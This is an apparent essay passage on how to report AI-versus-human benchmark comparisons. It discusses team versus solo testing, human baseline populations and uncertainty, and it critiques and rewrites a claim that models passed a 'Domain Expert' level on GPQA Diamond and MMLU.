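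How much a person benefits from working with an AI system depends on their skill relative to other people. Kulveit and colleagues describe work by Chen and Chan in which non-experts who asked a language model for feedback on their writing came closer to experts' quality. Experts who let the model write the first draft did worse because they stuck too closely to it. Reports of human-AI team results therefore need to specify the population, just as reports of percentiles do. The group that works without the model is also a human baseline.

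There are also practical reasons to keep testing AI systems alone. Recruiting people for every new model is slow and expensive, and the results vary with their skill, including at using AI. Simulated people would be cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues admit that they probably don't reproduce real users' biases and tiredness. They would use solo tests for basic screening and save tests with real participants for systems close to release. They also accept that a self-driving car has to be tested by itself.

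Many AI agents now work for hours without supervision, and a team score can't show what they will do in that time. Burnell and colleagues give a more general reason for comparing AI with people. They say that a system with every human mental ability would be a historic milestone, and that nobody can tell how close AI is to it without measuring people on the same tasks.

The claim that benchmarks push developers towards replacing workers is plausible but hard to check. In Anthropic's usage data, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, its AI assisted people in 52% of tasks in 2026, up from 47% in 2025, while solo benchmarks were dominant throughout. The case for team tests doesn't depend on the claim, because a solo percentile can't show how much a system helps the person using it.

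### What to state, and one claim rewritten

A reader can place an AI system among people only if the report describes both the system and the people it is compared with. The test conditions matter as much as the scores. In Epoch's tests on the card-based video game *Slay the Spire*, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Depending on the difficulty chosen, someone could accurately report that the system wins 98% of games or that it wins a fifth as often as the best players.

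Uncertainty also has several sources. Burnell and colleagues list poorly designed tasks, tests that don't isolate the ability they are meant to measure, and models that give different answers to the same question. A margin of error based only on the number of questions doesn't properly account for any of these.

The table applies a list of seven items to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's March 2026 claim that leading models had passed the "Domain Expert" level. That level is based on two scores from GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, and one from MMLU, a large collection of school, university and professional exam questions.

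| What to state | The "Domain Expert" claim |
|---|---|
| Population | On GPQA Diamond, scientists who had a PhD or were working towards one, in the question's own field |
| Sample size | Two groups of scientists on GPQA Diamond; no experts sat MMLU for the third score |
| Statistic | Averages of 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, and an estimate of 89.8% on MMLU |
| Conditions | Questions with fixed answers, and limited time for the people |
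| Number of attempts | One answer per person; the models' scores come from many sources, which may have used different settings |
| Uncertainty | The two groups of scientists were 11.5 points apart on the same 198 questions |
| Spread across subtasks | The lab left out eight benchmarks, mostly ones on which ordinary people do well and AI had struggled |

The statistic is the weakest item. The MMLU paper bases its estimate on the 95th percentile of exam-takers where that figure was known, and on educated guesses elsewhere. The tier therefore combines the average scientist's score on one test with a hypothetical top exam candidate's score on the other. The question selection also inflated the 81.2%.

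With this information, the claim would read:

*In 2025, the best language models overtook a composite expert on a scale fitted to 30 technical and scientific benchmarks. The expert's position comes from two groups of scientists, who averaged 81.2% and 69.7% on 198 multiple-choice questions, and from an estimated score on a second test. The scale leaves out eight benchmarks, including several on which people had a large lead. It doesn't show what share of experts the models outperformed, or whether they could do an expert's job.*

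That is too long for a headline. "AI outscores the average PhD scientist on multiple-choice science questions" would fit, and it includes the comparison group, the statistic and the type of test.
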